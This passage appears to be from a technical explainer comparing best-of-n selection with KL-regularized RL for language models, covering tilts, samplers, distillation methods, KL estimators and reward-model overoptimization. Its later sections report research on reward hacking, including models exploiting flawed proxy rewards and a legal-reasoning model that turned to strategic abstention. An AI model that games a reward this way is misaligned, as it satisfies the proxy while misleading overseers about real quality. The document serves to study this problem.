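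Some selection methods do worse than best-of-n at equal KL. Beirami and colleagues analyze a procedure that keeps drawing until an answer clears a fixed reward threshold. Its win rate is only 0.735 at the KL of best-of-4 and 0.920 at the KL of best-of-16. A hard threshold uses KL to remove every answer below it but doesn't distinguish among the answers above it. However, the procedure needs far fewer draws, averaging about 6 rather than 16 to reach the KL of best-of-16.

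### Rewards whose size matters

On the three answers, best-of-9 has a mean reward of 1.329 at a KL of 1.131 nats. The tilt at β = 0.5 has a higher mean, 1.385, and a lower KL, 1.106 nats. At the same KL as best-of-9, the tilt has a mean reward of about 1.397, so best-of-9's mean is roughly 5% lower.

This happens because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. In this example, C is a full point better than B, so the tilt gives C more than half of the probability. Best-of-9 gives more to B because it ignores how much better C is.

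We can check this explanation by scoring the same distributions on win rate. C ranks above B, but the reference policy rarely gives C, so C's win rate is only 0.15 higher than B's. Best-of-9 has a win rate of 0.861, within 0.0001 of the best possible policy at the same KL. Best-of-9 is suited to maximizing win rate, and it falls noticeably short of the optimum only when we count the size of the rewards.

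Reward model scores often follow something closer to a bell curve than to a uniform distribution. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the mean by σ · √(2 · KL), as the previous section noted. At the KL of best-of-16, the tilt raises the mean by 1.92σ, while best-of-16 raises it by 1.77σ. At n = 1,000, the gains are 3.44σ and 3.24σ. Best-of-n therefore gets 92% of the possible gain at n = 16 and 94% at n = 1,000, and the missing fraction shrinks very slowly as n grows.

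*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n, under strong assumptions, as a tilt on the raw reward with β of roughly σ/√(2 · ln n). Going from 16 samples to 256 would then reduce β by only about 30%, whereas on the log-quantile scale the same step reduces it by a factor of 17. Matching an n to a β therefore requires specifying the reward scale.

Best-of-n can also match the tilt on the raw reward exactly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that for continuous rewards this happens only if the rewards have a maximum and fall short of it by an exponentially distributed amount, so that answers become rarer the further they score below the maximum. The log-quantile identity explains this result, since for such rewards the raw score is a rescaled and shifted version of ln F. The paper also tests a discrete version with d equally likely answers, where the match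 is no longer exact but the KL between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/d². For n = 10 and d = 100, it is about 0.00002 nats.

Best-of-n ignores the size of rewards, which is a defect only if the size means something. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt that it does for reward models fitted to comparisons, since the comparisons contained no numerical scores. They consider win rate the more natural goal, and best-of-n does very well by that measure.

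This argument seems too strong when raters disagree. Under the usual formula for reward models, the gap between two answers' scores determines what share of raters would prefer the higher-scoring one, and best-of-n ignores the size of that gap. But a monotone rescaling of the scores can reverse which of two policies has the higher mean, so the raw mean is informative only if the formula fits the raters reasonably well.

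### Many prompts and one budget

Best-of-n with a fixed n moves about equally far in KL on every prompt that allows long and varied answers, whereas the tilt with a fixed β moves further on prompts whose answers differ more in reward.

Suppose two prompts have normally distributed rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the KL may average 1 nat across them. Using 1 nat on each prompt raises the mean reward by at most 2.83. Using a single β of 1.58 for both prompts gives a KL of 0.2 nats on the first and 1.8 on the second, and raises the mean by 3.16. The equal split loses 11% of the possible gain here, which is more than best-of-16 loses on a single prompt with normally distributed rewards.

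Best-of-n has this disadvantage because it uses the same n for every prompt, and a developer could use a larger n for prompts with more varied scores. Comparisons that average the KL over a set of prompts still give the tilt this advantage, unless the rewards are first converted to quantiles for each prompt.

### What happens with long answers

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves that best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum become equivalent as answers get longer, in the sense that the KL divergence between them, divided by the number of tokens m, goes to zero. The proof assumes that each token is drawn independently from the same distribution and that the reward is the sum of a score for each token. It also assumes that the number of samples grows exponentially with length, n = exp(m · δ), where δ is the KL budget per token.

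This is because, under these assumptions, the reward depends only on how often each token appears. Many mixtures of tokens reach a given high reward, but the tilt produces the one that is far more likely than the others under the reference policy. With exp(m · δ) draws, the sampler finds answers whose token mixture had a probability of about exp(−m · δ), and the best of those answers have nearly the tilt's mixture.

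The assumptions are strong, since words in real text depend on one another and readers don't judge an answer by adding up scores for its words. The required number of samples is also unrealistic. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer needs about 22,000 samples and a 400-token answer needs about 485 million.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, from October 2026, drops the independence assumption and lets each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward is a sum of local scores that depend on neighboring tokens and their context. Penalties for repetition have this form. The same limit holds for n = exp(m · δ). This setting is closer to language models, but the reward is still restrictive because a sum of local scores can't express, for example, that one wrong sign makes a whole proof wrong.

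Both theorems concern KL per token, so they would still hold if the total KL between the two policies stayed constant or grew more slowly than the length. The difference between total and per-token KL matters when scores are normally distributed, as sums of many independent scores tend to be. At equal KL from the reference policy, best-of-16 is then 0.29 nats from the tilt and best-of-1,000 is 0.67 nats from it. As n increases, the relative loss in reward shrinks, but the KL between the two distributions slowly grows.

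In simulations with single draws from more than 1,000 possible outcomes, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* found a much closer match, with the KL between the policies below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the KL stayed below 0.5 nats. The rewards in these simulations were logarithms of random probabilities. This may explain the close match, because the logarithm of a uniform random number has the exponential shape for which best-of-n equals the tilt. A bell-shaped reward would probably have given larger gaps.

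Mroueh provides a bound for finite n that requires a bounded reward but no assumption about tokens. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially as β falls. For a reward uniform on [0, 1] and n = 16, it guarantees only that the two policies are within about 10²⁰ nats of each other, which is too loose to be useful in this range.

### Samplers that come closer to the tilt

Best-of-n loses reward by always taking the top answer. Soft best-of-n instead draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). If nine draws include both B and C, it will sometimes return B, and how often depends on the gap between their rewards.

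For a fixed β, this procedure approaches the tilt as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence from the tilt to the sampler shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and that no faster rate is possible in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

KL(π* ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ (1/n) · sinh²(1/(2β))

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. At β = 0.5 the bound is 1.38/n, so 138 samples guarantee a KL of at most 0.01 nats. At β = 0.1 it is about 5,500/n, and the same guarantee takes around 550,000 samples. The n-fold cap makes some such growth unavoidable. A tilt that multiplies an answer's probability by 1,000 is out of reach for any rule that chooses among fewer than 1,000 samples.

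The paper compares both samplers on an example with three outcomes, the best of which has a reference probability of 5%. Plain best-of-n remains visibly below the optimal reward at its KL until n reaches about 50, by which point it already returns the best outcome most of the time. Soft best-of-n can come close to the optimum at every n if β is not too small. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the same reweighting to pools of 8,192 answers per prompt to approximate ideal RL without any training.

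Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead randomize the number of samples. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. For a uniform reward x, the probability density is

(μx + 1) · exp(μ(x − 1))

The exponential part is a tilt, and the factor in front of it changes more slowly. When Khalaf and colleagues matched Best-of-Poisson to the tilt at equal mean reward, its KL from the reference policy was never more than 0.007 nats higher than the tilt's. Plain best-of-n was already close by this measure, with an excess of about 0.023 nats at n = 3 and 0.002 at n = 16. The larger benefit of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any value, so a developer can choose an amount of optimization between best-of-1 and best-of-2.

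Khalaf and colleagues present their method, Best-of-Poisson, as an approximation to the optimum of RLHF. They regard the uniform reward as a mild assumption because any continuous reward becomes uniform when converted to quantiles. The conversion does not affect best-of-n, which depends only on ranks, but it changes the optimum of RL, since the tilt on quantiles is a different policy from the tilt on raw scores. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson returns the top-ranked answer among its draws, so it approximates only the tilt on quantiles. On the three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the size of the gaps would not affect Best-of-Poisson or best-of-n, but it would affect soft best-of-n.

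### When the reward is wrong

Most of these results measure the same reward that the method optimizes. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, point out that the earlier optimality results assume the proxy reward and the gold reward are the same. If they differ, being close to the tilted distribution is no longer an advantage in itself.

If two policies are close in KL, the average of any bounded quantity is nearly the same under both, including an unmeasured gold reward. With a uniform proxy reward and n = 16, best-of-n is 0.002 nats away from the tilt with the same mean. By Pinsker's inequality, their mean gold rewards then differ by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the answers in the top hundredth of the proxy ranking are all bad, best-of-16 returns one of them 14.9% of the time and the tilt at equal KL does so 15.7% of the time, so best-of-16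 protects almost no better than the tilt.

Best-of-n is reliably close to the optimum only when both methods use score quantiles. On raw scores, the two distributions can differ widely, and they differ most when the proxy gives a few rare answers extreme scores.

Sriraman and Block study best-of-n with a flawed reward model, measuring the flaw by how often the model orders two ordinary answers differently from the gold reward. They prove that, for win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within constant factors of the best possible method that only samples and scores answers. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they assumed a small squared error in the scores and measured performance by mean gold reward. The more complicated method they recommended mostly did no better in experiments than best-of-n with a tuned n. In both analyses, too large an n leads to overoptimization,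 and Sriraman and Block propose a regularized variant whose guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

Choosing n well requires some knowledge of the gold reward. Khalaf and colleagues prove that if the gold reward is bounded and depends only on the proxy score, its mean under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. The same holds for the tilt as β falls. A developer who measures the gold reward at a few settings and sees it decline after a peak therefore doesn't have to look for a second peak at larger n or smaller β.

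### When the optimizer is a network

All of these comparisons are between best-of-n and the exact tilted distribution, which RL training can only approximate. Best-of-n has no such approximation error, because drawing n answers and keeping the best gives an exact sample from π_n.

The identity from the previous section lets us compare best-of-n's error with a trained policy's. On the three answers, best-of-9 is 0.136 nats from the tilt at β = 0.5, so it falls 0.068 short of the optimum on the penalized objective. A trained policy beats it on that objective only if it ends up less than 0.136 nats from the tilt. For a uniform reward and n = 16, that threshold is about 0.002 nats, which leaves very little room for error in a real training run. This makes it less surprising that PPO and GRPO fell short of best-of-n in the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, even though RL's theoretical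 optimum is better.

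## How does training store the result of selection in a model's weights?

The most direct way to train on the result of selection is to draw n answers to each training prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, and fine-tune the model to imitate the kept answers. Meta used this method, which it called rejection sampling, for its 2023 open model Llama 2.

Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the answers that selection kept. As *BOND* points out, this minimizes KL(π_n ‖ π), the divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the model. With unlimited examples and a network that can represent any distribution, the minimum is zero and the model reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly.

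Results are weaker in practice. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, fine-tuned a small model on best-of-n samples of movie reviews and could not get a good balance of high reward and low KL from the reference policy. A likely reason is the direction of the KL that fine-tuning minimizes, which runs from best-of-n to the model. This KL averages over best-of-n's answers, so the loss is large if the model misses one of them but small if the model also gives answers that best-of-n would reject. A network that can't fit the target exactly therefore tends to spread its probability too widely.

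### Training towards the best-of-n distribution

Amini and colleagues' own method, variational best-of-n, reverses the divergence and minimizes KL(π ‖ π_n), which averages over the model's own answers. Apart from a small correction for repeated answers, this means maximizing

(n − 1) · E[ln F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This method is KL-regularized RL with the log-quantile reward from the previous section. Before training, the software draws answers from the reference policy to estimate F for each prompt, and PPO then maximizes the objective. The estimates hardly changed beyond 200 draws per prompt. Since n is only a coefficient here, training towards best-of-100 takes no more compute than training towards best-of-10. The trained model draws one answer per prompt instead of the n that best-of-n selection needs.

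In the movie-review experiment, where the reward was positive sentiment, best-of-n itself performed best. Amini and colleagues compared four fine-tuning methods by their share of the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on both KL and performance. With performance measured by win rate, variational best-of-n produced 50% of the front and ordinary PPO produced 4%. With mean reward, the shares were 50% and 33%.

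They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with n = 100, and scored the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. Best-of-100 again came first, and variational best-of-n came closest to it. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures but only matched it at high ones. For one post shown in the paper, the reference policy's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, variational best-of-n's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18. If that post is typical, training stored much of the benefit of selection, but not all.

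*BOND* minimizes a weighted sum of both divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. In tests on news summaries with n = 4, 8 and 16, equal weights reduced both divergences, whereas training on one alone did worse on the other. The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per training prompt, one from the model and two from a slightly older copy of it, called the anchor. It trains the model to imitate the better of the two anchor answers and penalizes the model's own answer if it scores below both.

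When Google DeepMind's researchers trained Gemma 7B with J-BOND, the model reached a higher reward at a given KL than it did with ordinary RL at any of four values of β. J-BOND's best checkpoint solved 54.2% of the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 45.4% for ordinary RL's best. The gain was much smaller in side-by-side comparisons with other companies' models. Against one opponent, J-BOND averaged 0.36 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and ordinary RL averaged 0.34.

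### When the trained model will be sampled again

These methods train a model to give one good answer. Many developers also sample the trained model several times and keep the best answer, which changes what training should aim for.

Suppose a developer trains a model to match best-of-4 exactly, at a KL of 0.636 nats, then draws four answers from it and keeps the best. This is equivalent to best-of-16 from the reference policy, and it beats the reference policy's own best-of-4 80% of the time. A second model, at almost the same KL of 0.634 nats, gives an answer from the top 5% of the reference ranking 43% of the time, and otherwise a random answer from the remaining 95%. With one draw each, the second model beats the reference policy 69% of the time, while the first does so 80% of the time. With the best of four draws each, the second model beats the reference policy about 87% of the time.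 Its many mediocre answers do little harm because the selection step discards them.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best policy for such a procedure still solves a KL-regularized RL problem, but with a transformed reward. The method first converts each score to its quantile u under the reference policy. For single draws, u itself is the optimal reward for win rate, and ln u is almost as good. If the developer will keep the best of several draws, neither is optimal. The optimal reward then depends on the trained policy, because the value of a good answer depends on what the other draws are likely to contain. Balashankar and colleagues therefore alternate between computing the reward and computing the policy until both stop changing.

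The exponentials e^(5u) for two draws and e^(10u) for four come close to this optimum. Under e^(10u), moving from the 90th percentile to the top adds more reward than moving from the bottom to the 90th. For a developer worried about an attacker who samples many times and keeps the most harmful answer, the right transformation is something like −e^(−10u), which concentrates training on removing the worst answers.

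In experiments with a Google chat model, the method raised best-of-4 win rates for helpfulness by 8–12% over ordinary RL. Part of that gain comes from the conversion to quantiles, which the ordinary run lacked. Regardless of the experimental results, the policy that is best for a single draw is, in theory, generally not the best one for best-of-n selection.

### How rounds compound

Training can also repeat the cycle of selecting and imitating. If one draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y with probability F(y), the best of n independent draws does so with probability F(y)^n. A model that imitates best-of-n perfectly has this probability for a single draw, so the best of n draws from that model scores no higher than y with probability F(y)^(n²). After k rounds of perfect imitation, the exponent is n^k, so the model matches best-of-n^k from the original reference policy. *BOND*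 bases its training method on this identity.

With n = 8, the numbers grow very fast.

| Rounds | Equivalent n | KL (nats) | Draws per example | Chance of a top-millionth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | 8 | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 64 | 3.17 | 16 | 0.006% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 9.40 | 40 | 3.2% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 13.56 | 56 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 19.79 | 80 | >99.9% |

The last column gives the probability that the trained model's answer falls in the top millionth of the original ranking. Ten rounds use 80 draws per example and, in theory, have the same effect as picking the best of more than a billion draws. The n-fold cap still applies, but at 8^10 it rules out almost nothing. OpenAI's remark that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization doesn't hold once training can save the result of each round.

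RL with a KL penalty also compounds if the developer resets the reference policy to the newly trained model after each round. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generators, derives the rule. Each round, if it reaches the exact optimum, multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to rescaling, so k rounds multiply it by exp(k·r/β). A single round with β divided by k would give the same result.

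The three answers from the earlier sections show this. One tilt at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. Resetting the reference to this policy and tilting again at β = 1 gives 0.133, 0.350 and 0.517, the same as tilting the original reference once at β = 0.5. The second policy is only 0.28 nats from the reset reference but 1.11 nats from the original one. A developer who monitors only the KL in the current penalty would therefore greatly underestimate how far the model has moved from the original reference.

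Many methods move the reference gradually instead of resetting it. *BOND* compared the two on Gemma 7B. A reference whose weights were a running average of the model's weights gave the same growth in reward as one replaced every 50 steps, with a smaller increase in KL. Zhu and colleagues note that averaging weights does not follow the exact rule for compounding tilts, though the tilt still accumulates, but more slowly. With either method, the length of the run determines how much the model is optimized, because the model does not eventually reach a fixed n or β.

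### Where compounding falls short

The identity for repeated best-of-n assumes exact imitation, and the billion-fold figure is very sensitive to this assumption. If a model that trains on best-of-8 samples ends up only as good as best-of-4 in every round, ten rounds give 4^10, or about a million, instead of a billion, and the KL is 12.9 nats instead of 19.8. Imitation can also fail in ways that aren't equivalent to any best-of-n, such as dropping rare good answers that later rounds would have selected.

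The KL figures also hold only if no two answers tie. With a pass/fail verifier, all passing answers tie, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others. In the arithmetic example, where the reference policy is right 20% of the time, one round at n = 8 raises the pass rate to 83%, and a second raises it above 99.999%. The remaining eight rounds change almost nothing, and the KL never exceeds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, far below the 19.8 in the table.

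Finally, the training data must contain the answers that later rounds would amplify. Suppose the first round draws eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and some kind of answer appears once in a million draws. There is only about an 8% chance that it appears among these 80,000 draws. If it doesn't, perfectly imitating the sample will not make it more common, although the table's formula would have multiplied its probability by up to eight. A network might still make such answers more likely by generalizing from similar ones, but the theory doesn't determine by how much.

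The experiments in *BOND* support a modest version of the compounding claim, that small steps can add up to a large one. On news summaries, repeated training towards best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept raising the reward after single-stage runs at n = 4, 8 and 16 had levelled off. Repeated and single-stage training reached essentially the same reward at the same KL. The experiments don't show that a model can reach the equivalent of n in the billions.

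### Why a training run does not end at the tilt

An ordinary RL run updates the weights along the policy gradient, the direction in weight space that increases the objective fastest, rather than training the model to imitate selected answers. The exponential tilt describes only the policy an ideal run would end with.

Amini and colleagues note that the formula for the optimum assumes that some setting of the network's weights produces it. If none does, training can at best find the closest policy that the network can represent, which may be less varied than the tilt, for the reasons given in the section on the tilt.

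Another obstacle is that training runs end early, and an unfinished run is generally not a milder tilt. Suppose each of the three answers has its own adjustable score, and the policy turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A gradient step then changes each score in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − mean reward)

At the start, this is −0.245 for A, +0.163 for B and +0.083 for C. C is the better answer, but B's score rises about twice as fast because the model gives B five times as often. The first steps therefore lower C's probability relative to B's, whereas a tilt raises it at every β. The KL penalty has no effect on the first step because the model has not changed yet.

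This effect can last for most of a run. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-prompt problem in which the reference policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. Best-of-26 would return that answer 99% of the time. But REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, first drives the probability of the best answer almost to zero, even as the mean reward rises. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and the number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the target reward approaches the maximum. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

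The result holds with exact gradients and for any strength of KL penalty. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the collapse early on. Huang and colleagues designed this example as a worst case, so it doesn't show that language models usually behave this way. But the same collapse may be one reason PPO and GRPO fell short of best-of-n in the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

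Huang and colleagues address this by repeatedly resetting the reference to the current policy. A strong penalty makes each stage easy to solve, and the resets let the policy keep improving. They prove that this is efficient for a simplified model with fixed pretrained features. In the ideal theory, k stages at β, with a reset between stages, produce the same policy as one run at β/k, but gradient training can be far faster in stages.

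Training also differs from selection because prompts share the same weights. Best-of-n treats every prompt separately, whereas an update on one prompt changes the model's answers to others, which can be useful. Amini and colleagues trained their summarizer only on posts from two relationship forums, and it did about as well on posts from other forums. The model had learned something general about which summaries score highly. But the change on a new prompt doesn't come from any draws on that prompt, and we can't predict its size from the tilt formula or the n-fold cap.

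### The gradient of the penalty

The choice of estimator for the KL can change what the penalty does. The simplest, K1, is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) from the first section. A popular alternative, K3, uses the inverse ratio ρ = π_ref/π:

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

In the arithmetic question, when the probability of 408 has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, K1 is 0.405 for the answer 408 and −0.134 for 418, while K3 is 0.072 for 408 and 0.009 for 418. Averaged over the model's answers, both equal the true KL of 0.028 nats. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and typically varies less.

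Training, however, needs the gradient of the KL, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two places to put the penalty. One is in the reward, where the penalty is subtracted and the algorithm treats it like any other reward. The other is in the loss, where the software differentiates the penalty directly but ignores how changing the weights changes which answers the model samples.

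| Estimator | Placement | Gradient of the stated KL penalty? | Training on current samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | yes | stable |
| K1 | loss | no, it averages to zero | often unstable |
| K3 | reward | no | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | loss | no | stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but no systematic pull towards the reference policy. The gradient lowers the log-probability of every sampled answer equally, and on average these changes cancel because the probabilities must add up to one. A run with this setting can have a nominal β of 0.1 but effectively no penalty. Shah and colleagues confirmed that the runs that stayed stable performed much like runs with β = 0.

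K3 in the loss, the setting that GRPO made popular, does restrain the model, but its gradient for each token is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy, instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). This changes the optimum, so even a perfect optimizer would not reach the tilt. If A, B and C are single tokens and β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.172, 0.121 and 0.707, instead of the tilt's 0.133, 0.350 and 0.517. B becomes less than half as likely as before, even though it is better than the reference policy's average answer.

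Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. Both models scored higher on every test when the K1 estimate of the KL divergence was in the reward than when the K3 estimate was in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B with β = 0.05, the relative gain in accuracy was 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions, which were not part of training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was larger on maths than on science.

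Reusing slightly old samples creates another error unless the software reweights each sample by how much its probability has changed since the model generated it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that GRPO's KL term lacks the correct weighting and derived a version that has it. The paper's complete method, which also updates the reference policy periodically, scored up to six percentage points higher on competition maths than DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO.

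### What recent recipes do with the KL term

Many recent recipes avoid these problems by omitting the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two open model families, dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but warn that omitting it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or an AI judge. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and maths reasoning, omitted the penalty because its two GPUs could not hold both the model and a reference copy.

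Other developers found the penalty useful. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that it stabilized long runs and helped maintain variety. But it eventually came to dominate the loss and the model stopped improving, so the developers periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO model trained from scratch with rare rewards got worse over time without a KL term. The penalty used the copy of the model that had generated the latest samples, so it limited each update without tying the model to its starting point. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty to the original model could stabilize training on samples from much older versions of the model.

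Two recipes that both use a KL penalty can therefore have very different ideal endpoints.

| Reference in the penalty | Example | Ideal endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | GRPO as first published | tilt at β, if the gradient is correct |
| Reset k − 1 times | *Scaling Up RL* | tilt at β/k |
| Latest sampling copy | GRPO in *Target Policy Optimization* | only top-scoring answers |
| None | *Aryabhata 2* | only top-scoring answers |

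In the last two rows, the limited length of the run and the limits on each update keep the model from giving only top-scoring answers. Huang and colleagues add that some algorithms implicitly contain a moving reference. Training for the 2025 Kimi models, for instance, fitted the log-ratio between the new policy and a recent one to the reward. A recipe can thus keep each step close to the last one without a separate KL penalty. The published β, or its absence, is a poor guide to the total distance, which a developer can learn only by measuring the trained model's KL from the original.

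## What happened when both methods were run against the same flawed reward?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran PPO and best-of-n against the same flawed proxy reward models and tracked the gold reward as optimization increased. As KL from the reference policy grew, PPO both improved and damaged the gold reward more slowly than best-of-n did. At equal proxy reward, the two methods had similar gold rewards.

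### A large reward model in place of people

Human judgments were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so Gao and colleagues used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The reference policy in the main runs was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained to imitate human demonstrations.

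PPO and best-of-n then optimized each proxy. Best-of-n went up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats by the formula in the section on equal KL. In one of the paper's examples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picks the answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
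| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer with the highest proxy score is correct at n = 10 but nonsense at n = 30. The gold reward recovers at larger n and even rates the pothole above the sponge, so the gold model has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold score and what people want. Individual questions are about as erratic as this one, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

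### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d = √KL, with the reference policy's average set to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Each method has its own α and β, and this β is not the weight on KL from the earlier sections. Here α is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. For best-of-n the penalty grows in proportion to d, so the curve is a parabola. For RL it grows only with the logarithm of d, so the curve bends more slowly and has a long decline.

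| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| d where the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-n thus loses its whole gain at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL. RL loses its gain at e times the d of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when the KL is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples it is still 1.16. Best-of-n can therefore go well past its best setting without a large drop in gold reward.

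The best-of-n formula is unusually well supported. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

They also suggest what α and β measure. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold reward then rises by a fixed fraction of each extra proxy point:

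variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Such noise makes the proxy overestimate the gold reward, but it doesn't make the gold reward fall as the proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues link this effect to α. They attribute the observed fall, and so β, mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

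Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods, which fits this reading. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same.

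The RL formula also gives a rough estimate of what fresh feedback is worth. If a developer splits a run of total length d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

The extra term, β · d · ln k, is the benefit of replacing the reward model before the policy has moved too far. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment.

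### Equal KL and equal proxy reward

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach either the same improvement or the same amount of overoptimization. Read literally, the KL plots make PPO look safer, because it has overoptimized less at a given KL.

Gao and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats of KL. PPO starts each update from the previous update's policy. Without a penalty, its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the KL. The same KL therefore corresponds to very different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

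The two methods gave much more similar curves when the gold reward was plotted against the proxy reward instead. Early on, RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold, so it needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward. Later, RL reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n did before further optimization against the flawed proxy began to lower it.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an older experiment, supports the same conclusion. It compared best-of-n with PPO policies trained at different strengths of KL penalty. At a given average reward, human labelers found the summaries from the two methods similar in quality, but the PPO policies were further from the reference in KL, even with the penalty.

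Best-of-n usually comes fairly close to the highest proxy reward possible at its KL. If PPO needs many more nats of KL to reach the same proxy reward, it must have changed the model in ways that the proxy doesn't reward. Those changes may be harmless, but if they weren't, the harm wouldn't show up in the proxy score.

All of these runs used PPO, and other RL algorithms may behave differently. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO, DAPO and RLOO by training models that handle images and text on an unreliable reward. All three algorithms score each answer against others to the same prompt. At 2 billion parameters, models trained with GRPO exploited the reward much less than those trained with DAPO or RLOO. At 8 billion, DAPO was about as robust as GRPO, but RLOO was still much worse. GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high reward at the smaller size, so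 it may have seemed safer partly because it optimized less in the same time.

The rise and fall itself carries over to newer training methods. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found it in models trained for legal reasoning, where the true reward again rose with KL and then declined. The models had switched to a different type of output, which the paper describes as strategic abstention, and had not simply become less capable.

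### Why KL is a poor yardstick across methods

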